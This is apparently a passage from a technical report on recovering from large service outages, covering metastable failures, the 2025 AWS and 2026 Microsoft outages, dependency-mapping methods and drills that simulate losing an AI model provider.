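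Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally gets 80. Users' programs try each request up to three times. If a brief fault makes every request fail, the service receives 240 a second. It still receives 240 after the fault has gone, because requests wait in the queue so long that users' programs give up and send them again. As Brooker explains, the service can be fully occupied with work that nobody is waiting for any more. To recover, engineers have to stop the retries or cut new requests below about 33 a second, well under the usual 80.

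Some work, such as email or refund requests, can't be thrown away. If a service that can handle 100 requests a second is down for an hour while 80 a second arrive, 288,000 pile up. New requests keep arriving at the same rate after it restarts, so it can clear only 20 old ones a second, which takes four hours. If it normally ran at half its capacity, clearing the backlog would take one hour.

Empty caches have a similar effect. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system handle 3,000. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle. Engineers have to let users back in slowly while the cache refills.

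Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55% of cases engineers reduced the load directly, for example by refusing requests, and in others they rebooted servers to clear the queues. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one lasted more than three days. These durations are probably longer than is typical, because companies tend to publish reports only on serious incidents. The researchers also used their judgement where reports lacked detail.

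Bronson and colleagues consider the feedback loop, not the trigger, to be the root cause, since many different triggers can start the same loop. Brooker agrees and adds that ordinary performance targets can make the loop worse. Adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team may think it has made the service more reliable when it has made a long outage more likely.

### Amazon, 19–20 October 2025

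Amazon fixed the original fault in this outage in less than three hours, but recovery took most of the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the fault was in the software that updates the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Two copies of an update program were running at once. One, running late, replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, leaving DynamoDB's main address record in Northern Virginia empty. Engineers had to repair the record themselves because the software couldn't.

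| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 1:15 a.m. | A temporary fix gets important internal tools working |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the DNS records |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit incoming work and start restarting the lease managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual servers start to launch again, but many lack network access |
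| 10:36 a.m. | Network set-up for new servers is back to normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | Launches are fully back to normal |

EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, took much longer to recover than DynamoDB. Before a physical machine can host a new virtual server, it needs a lease, a short-term registration with a program that manages it. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the lease managers tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It closely matches the definition of a metastable failure because the overload continued after the DNS fault had gone.

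Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several fixes before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the lease managers, which emptied the queues. It took 74 minutes from then to renew every lease.

The next layer, the system that connects new servers to the network, then had a large backlog, so servers launched without a connection. Health checks treated some of these as broken and removed working equipment from service, which reduced capacity further. The automatic removal was designed for a few broken machines, but thousands were only half started, so engineers turned it off at 9:36 a.m.

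EC2 launches fully recovered 11 hours and 25 minutes after the DNS repair. Some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, waited until 4:05 the following morning. Credentials on their servers had expired during the outage, so automation tried to replace the servers, which required new launches.

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so customers who had followed AWS's advice to keep spare servers ready would have avoided the launch problem, though not the other faults. Customers also couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but a system that checks accounts was returning incorrect results and blocking legitimate users. The site could bypass that system only if it didn't respond.

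### Microsoft, 12–13 November 2026

Most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for much of a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect users to the service. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July with a Windows fix made for those servers. Affected servers stopped responding under heavy load.

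The load was high because Microsoft's automation had moved Teams traffic onto the same gateway about 15 hours earlier, and because US business hours were at their peak. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of use. As each server froze, the system sent its traffic to the others, which froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

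Restarting the servers didn't work at first. "As servers returned to service, they were immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic," the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna wrote in a post quoted by ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026) reports that Microsoft's automatic recovery system couldn't handle so many frozen servers at once, and that its rollback tools couldn't quickly undo a change that was months old. Engineers began restoring the earlier code at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began. They brought servers back in groups, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. The main effects ended at 16:10.

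Bringing servers back in groups works better than bringing them back one at a time, because the first few would be overloaded. Suppose a region has 100 gateway servers that can each handle 100 requests a second, and users send a total of 8,000. If engineers reconnect ten servers, those ten get eight times as much traffic as they can handle. If engineers restart 90 before letting users in, the servers can cope, as long as retries don't add more than 1,000 requests a second. Microsoft had already recovered a different gateway gradually in October 2025 "to ensure stability", according to Boston University's notice to staff and students, *RESOLVED* (2025).

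This outage is a less certain example of a metastable failure than Amazon's. The defect stayed on the servers until engineers restored the old code, so the original cause was still present when the restarted servers froze. Waiting traffic slowed the recovery, but it is unclear from Microsoft's account whether the system would have stayed down without the defect.

Microsoft had a second gateway that Teams could use, but Exchange Online had too much traffic for it. A backup route may not help a large service at all if it can't carry all of that service's traffic.

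The outage also affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant, but AI doesn't seem to have caused it. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Liz Fong-Jones of the monitoring company Honeycomb says that such cascades have been happening for decades and have nothing to do with AI-written code.

### What AI adds to a restart

A restart takes longer when servers have to load a model's weights. *InstantInfer* (2026) measured startup times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights and about 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) cut startup times for six models from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds, and *FlashBoot* (2026) aims to load weights in under a second across a rack of machines.

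Loading one copy takes five minutes, which is short compared with the outages above, but loading hundreds at once could be the main difficulty. Suppose P runs 500 copies of a model whose weights take up two terabytes, and all of them have to load from a store that can send 100 gigabytes a second. Loading them all takes almost three hours. If each server that has the weights instead copies them to another server, and each transfer takes five minutes, the number of copies doubles every five minutes and all 500 are ready in about 45 minutes.

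Faster methods can add dependencies too. The system that reached 11–21 seconds reuses preparation work that another server has done and stored in a shared pool. After a regional power failure, the pool may be empty or unreachable, so startup could take as long as before. P should therefore plan its recovery around the slower time.

AI agents also create a new kind of feedback loop. An agent calls a model many times in one session, and each call relies on a cache of earlier calculations. This is the kind of cache whose loss Claude mistook for a surge in demand. When too many sessions share a server, they push each other's calculations out of the cache. Redoing the work slows the server, so sessions take longer and more of them are open at once. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) found that this can keep a server slow after a burst of traffic has ended.

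Refusing new requests, the usual fix, worked much less reliably there than suspending sessions already in progress. That makes sense, because the existing sessions keep the cache too full. Suspending them is a harder decision for a provider, though, because a suspended agent may be halfway through changing a customer's database.

Retries can also overload model servers. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an engineer's test in which retries after an eight-second timeout raised the load on a model server by 35%. At that rate, a server already at 80% of its capacity would go to 108%. To deal with this, the engineer limited the queue to 150 requests, dropped the least important ones, and had users' programs wait for varying periods before retrying. One test on one type of chip can't show how large the effect would be at a big provider.

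Adding servers can relieve overload, but AI accelerators, the chips that run models, are expensive and often fully booked. Even ordinary servers can run out during a recovery. After its 2023 outage, Datadog added machines to process the data that had piled up, and reached Google Cloud's limit of 15,500 machines for its network. It couldn't add more for nearly four hours, until Google raised the limit. In another region, new machines needed certificates from Datadog's secrets store, which became unstable because so many requested them at once. OpenAI and Cloudflare also had overload problems late in their recoveries, when many services or users came back at the same time.

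### Who should get capacity first

When only some of the servers are back, a provider has to decide whether customers' live requests, the backlog or its own tools come first. During its October outage, Amazon delayed background jobs in its Lambda service to make way for requests that someone was waiting on. Datadog restored its customers' data before its own monitoring data, which left gaps in the graphs that engineers later used to work out what had gone wrong.

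P could avoid that choice by permanently reserving some capacity for recovery tools. Otherwise, its incident-response agent would have to compete with customers' retries when engineers need it most. The agent uses very little capacity compared with customers, who would hardly notice the reservation.

But idle accelerators cost money all year. Suppose P reserves two of its 1,000 model servers. Over a year, those two cost as much as running all 1,000 for about 17.5 hours. Suppose also that P has ten hours of outages a year in which the agent would have no capacity without the reserve. If the agent shortens them by 10%, as AI-written hypotheses did in Google's controlled comparison, the reserve saves one hour a year. It then pays for itself only if an hour of outage costs P more than 17.5 times as much as an hour of running all its servers. If the agent shortened outages by 44%, the threshold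 would fall to about four times.

Reserved servers may also fail along with the rest, for instance if P gives them the same faulty update on the same day. Unlike a reserve for recovery tools, spare capacity open to everyone makes a metastable failure less likely and clears backlogs faster.

P could reduce the cost by using the two servers for work it can interrupt, such as internal experiments. It would then need a way to reclaim them when its scheduler is down, perhaps a switch on each machine that stops that work and starts the agent's model from a local copy of the weights.

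The case for reserving capacity is much stronger for login, logs and the deployment tool, so P should reserve capacity for these first. They start earlier, engineers can't do without them, and they run on ordinary processors that cost far less than accelerators. P can also ask its cloud companies in advance for higher limits on emergency servers. This may cost nothing until P uses the servers.

The retailer can choose which of its own systems to restore first, though it can't decide who gets P's capacity. It should restore the order database and refund ledger before the assistant, which can't give useful answers without them. The retailer should also limit how fast it processes the refund requests that piled up during the outage, so that they don't use up its request allowance at P while new customers are waiting.

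## Finding hidden dependencies before an incident

P's engineers can work out a restart order only if they know which services depend on which others. Architecture diagrams omit many of these links, such as a repair tool's update check, because people draw them to explain how a product works. Engineers can find the missing links by asking each service's owner, recording real traffic, blocking a dependency in a test, or holding a live drill.

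| Method | What it needs | What it produces | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inventory | Answers from each service's owner | A list of links and how much each one matters | Links the owner forgot or never knew about | Staff time, again and again as services change |
| Traffic records | Software that records calls or connections | A map of the links in use | Links with no traffic during the recording | Slower services and extra storage |
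| Blocking test | A filter or sealed test machine, and a procedure to run | A pass or fail, and often the link responsible | Conditions that nobody put in the test | Time to write and maintain tests |
| Live drill | Staff, a scenario and permission to disrupt systems | Times, and failures of people as well as tools | Scenarios that nobody tried | Disruption and the risk of a real outage |

### Asking the owners

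Atlassian used its survey of service owners to arrange its platform in layers, with Amazon's cloud at the bottom and products such as Jira at the top. Its rules allow a service to have hard dependencies only on lower layers. If every service complies, no loop of hard dependencies can exist, because a chain of dependencies that only goes down can't return to its start.

The company then tested its understanding by talking through an imaginary disaster. In March 2023, 40 people from 26 teams and the programme's own staff spent eight hours simulating the 6.5 days of work needed to recover the whole platform. In separate fire drills, the networking team had trouble rebuilding the network from layer 4 because it kept the necessary code in products on layers 17 and 36.

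Atlassian now copies such code to a simple store on Amazon's cloud, and its normal builds use that copy. The company chose this over an emergency-only tool because engineers would notice a fault in something they use every day.

Over four years, the programme removed hundreds of circular dependencies. Atlassian hasn't published how long a full recovery would now take. The best evidence of progress is the separate cloud it built from scratch for government customers, using its dependency data to decide what to start first. But a new cloud has no damaged data or waiting customers, so this was easier than recovering from an outage.

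### Recording real traffic

Owners can't report links they don't know about, so Atlassian also updates its map from records of network traffic. Another method, distributed tracing, attaches an identifier to each request and records every service that handles it. According to @Scale's *Untangling Dependencies @ Scale*, outages that start in a dependency take Meta twice as long to mitigate as others, and tracing helped halve that time for two of its apps.

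A recording of network traffic shows only the links used while it ran. In *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple*, Landau, Blanken and colleagues (2025) tested four mapping tools on three sample applications. In one application with 34 links, the best tools found 27, partly because some services never contacted each other during the test.

Address translation, which replaces a service's network address with a gateway's, can also hide links between services. When services in another application communicated through public addresses, the tool Coroot found only 19% of the links, and more than half of the links it reported were wrong. Ripple, the researchers' own tool, found all the links by adding an identifier to the network packets. This added 0.7 to 3.1 milliseconds to average response times, which were normally about 28 to 40 milliseconds.

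Traces can also be incomplete. *Lifting the veil on Meta’s microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) reports that in one set of Meta's traces, 80% of the call paths that reached a third level broke off there. *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss* (Huye, 2026) reports errors in 85–99% of the traces in two public Alibaba datasets.

Even perfect traces of normal traffic would be a poor guide to recovery. The retailer's rollback tool might call P only a few times a year, so a week of traces would probably miss that dependency. Traces also don't show whether a service could work without something it calls.

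### Blocking a dependency

GitHub wanted to know whether its deployment scripts would work while github.com was down. The machines that run the scripts also serve customers, so GitHub couldn't block github.com for everything on them. In 2026 it described a filter that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and affects only the deployment scripts.

GitHub runs each deployment script in its own group of processes. A filter redirects the group's DNS lookups to a program that checks each name against a block list. If the script tries to reach github.com, the lookup fails and the log shows which command caused it. GitHub also gets a list of every domain that each deployment contacts. The rollout took six months.

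The filter could miss an indirect dependency. If a script calls an internal service that then contacts GitHub from another machine, the second call is outside the filtered group. A block list also stops only the domains someone has added to it, though engineers can check the list of contacted domains for unexpected entries.

Belljar, the toolset Meta used to restart its scheduler, is also a test system. It takes the opposite approach to GitHub's filter, blocking everything except an approved list. Engineers specify the services they expect to be available, the commands that start their own service, and a check that it is healthy. Belljar then runs the commands on virtual machines that can reach only the approved services, to test whether the engineers' service recovers.

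Teams usually begin with everything available and remove services one at a time. Some of the dependencies they found were very unlikely to appear on a diagram. An upgrade from Python 2 to Python 3 had made recovery tools depend on obscure services, and a permission check had made emergency tools depend on Meta's web front end. Meta also found that the dependencies services need for recovery don't match the ones it gets from traces.

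Finding a circular dependency in advance can save hours. Meta's system for distributing software once became overloaded and needed more servers, but new servers had to download their software from that same system. Engineers had already identified the problem and tested a workaround.

Belljar is weaker at finding what a service needs after it has started, because the person writing a test may not know which functions other teams rely on. Meta therefore uses records of live calls to identify functions the tests should cover, but the tests still missed the loop in its scheduler.

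### Live drills

A blocking test can show that a command works, but not that anyone can find it at three in the morning. Google holds a company-wide drill every year that lasts several days, according to *Weathering the Unexpected*. One drill simulated an earthquake that disabled a data centre near Google's headquarters. Network Computing's *Google Vs. Zombies -- And Worse* reports that some engineers had arranged for their systems to switch to office workstations, which nobody could reach once the login system failed too.

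Drills can cause the outages they are meant to prevent, so Meta introduced its power-cut tests in stages. It began with regions not yet in service and copies of live ones, then moved to its newest and smallest live regions, and finally to large ones. Meta decided beforehand that it would tolerate brief errors but not lost data or lasting effects outside the region. During the tests, engineers waited about as long as they would in a real incident before redirecting work, because redirecting it sooner would have made the results look better.

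A successful drill is good evidence only about failures similar to the one staff practised. Facebook's drills before 2021, for example, had never simulated the loss of its backbone.

### A model-off drill

An organisation that relies on AI can block its model provider, login system and cloud region in turn, and time each step of the recovery path. The furniture retailer could do this on a test copy of its assistant. The organiser plants a fault, such as an instruction to refund customers without an order number, and the team has to find and repair it. It does this once with nothing blocked, for comparison, and then once with each block. Each round needs a different fault of similar difficulty, or the team will get faster by remembering the answer.

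The blocks have to be thorough:

- **Model provider:** Block P for the assistant, the recovery tools and engineers' laptops. This would also expose any AI tools that staff use unofficially.
- **Login system:** Sign everyone out first, because existing logins may keep working, as they did at Cloudflare in November 2025.
- **Cloud region:** Block everything the retailer keeps there, including backups and the build pipeline. This won't reveal whether its paging company uses the same region, so staff have to ask.

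The organiser should be able to lift each block without using the system it affects. If a step takes longer than an hour, the organiser lifts the block for that step so that the team can try the remaining steps.

Two measures summarise each round:

Share completed = steps finished within the limit / steps tried

Added minutes = total time with the block − total time without it

A step that reaches the limit counts as 60 minutes, so the added time is then a minimum. Here are some invented results, in minutes:

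| Step | Nothing blocked | Model provider | Login system | Cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| Diagnose | 15 | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| Reach the system | 2 | 2 | Not done (60) | 10 |
| Stop the harm | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Reverse or switch | 10 | 35 | 15 | Not done (60) |
| Restart | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Verify | 10 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 122 | 128 | 190 |
| **Share completed** | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
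| **Added minutes** | – | 72 | At least 78 | At least 140 |

Losing the model provider and losing the login system add nearly the same time, but the team can finish on its own only when it loses the model provider. Without the login system, it can't reach the assistant, and it completes the later steps only because the organiser lifts the block. In a real outage it would have finished two of the seven steps, so the retailer should record the first step that fails as well as the share.

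How often a failure happens matters as well as how much time it adds, so the worst round isn't necessarily the one to fix first. If P fails four times a year, its failures add 288 minutes a year. A login failure every two years would add at least 39 minutes a year, and a regional failure every five years at least 28. The actual time for these two could be far higher, because a team that can't log in may have to wait for the whole outage to end. A working emergency account also costs little, so the retailer might reasonably start with that.

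Once the team can recover with any one service blocked, it should try blocking two at once. For example, GitLab's *AI Gateway*, a runbook for replacing a failed model provider, describes two ways to change the default model. The normal way is a new deployment, which takes about 30 to 60 minutes. The faster way is to change a setting in Vault, a secrets store, and rerun a deployment job. Blocking only the model provider would leave both methods available, but both might fail if the deployment system were also down.

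The organiser should also simulate a partial outage by making a quarter of P's requests fail.

### Why the findings go out of date

A dependency map starts going out of date as soon as engineers finish it. Huye and colleagues found that Meta deployed 180,000 new services in 22 months and retired almost 90% of them. Much of this turnover came from a platform that runs each machine-learning model as a separate service. Only 40% of Meta's ordinary services existed throughout the period.

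Suppose the retailer's recovery path has 20 links, and each has a 1% chance of changing in any month. The map has about an 82% chance of still being correct after one month, but only 9% after a year.

Engineers can automatically repeat the checks that take less work. *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025) proposes rebuilding the map from traces whenever someone changes the code. GitHub's filter runs with every deployment. But if P moves to a different cloud, nothing in the retailer's code changes, so no automatic check will start. The retailer should therefore also hold drills on fixed dates.

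People's skills fade too. Lopreiato and colleagues explain that Meta made recovery drills mandatory for their team because major outages are so rare that engineers hardly ever use the tools.

### Whether AI should draw the map

AI could do much of the tedious work of reading code and documents. *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026) tested how well a language model identifies links between services from written requirements. With examples in its prompt, the model found 95% of the links, and 72% of the links it reported were real. At those rates, in a system with 100 links, it would find 95 and also report about 37 false ones. Without examples, it would find 84 and report about 91 false ones.

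Models also make mistakes when they read code. In *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026), a model correctly identified all the dependencies of 93% of the functions that researchers checked by hand. If its mistakes were independent, it would get a chain of ten functions entirely right only about half the time.

The researchers also note that models are much better at finding what a piece of code calls than at finding what calls it. An engineer should therefore ask a model what each recovery tool needs rather than which tools need P.

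Invented links are less dangerous here than missed ones, because a blocking test can quickly rule out an invented link. The retailer could therefore use a model to suggest links, then test them without a model. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) describes using language models to plan and run whole experiments that deliberately break a system, and then to improve the system. This could make such tests affordable for small firms. But the same model might overlook a dependency both when it writes the code and when it plans the test, so a person should choose at least some of the faults to test. The finished map should also be readable when P is down.

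### Flaws that no block can reveal

Blocking P shows which tools need P's service, but not whether P's model and Q's would misread the same graph, because two models can share that weakness without being connected. The retailer could pass all three rounds by switching to Q and still have two models that make the same wrong diagnosis.

The verification step can hide this problem. If a second model wrongly approves the repair, the team will still record a completed step and a good time. A substitute model may also give a plausible answer from old data because it failed to call the tool that fetches current orders. The organiser, who knows the planted fault, should therefore check the diagnosis and the repair against the order database and refund ledger.

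Even then, a drill includes too few faults to measure how often two models fail together. In the earlier example, 6% of faults got past both of the retailer's monitors. A drill with three planted faults would have about a 17% chance of including at least one such fault, so the retailer still needs the separate test in which both monitors examine 200 known faults.
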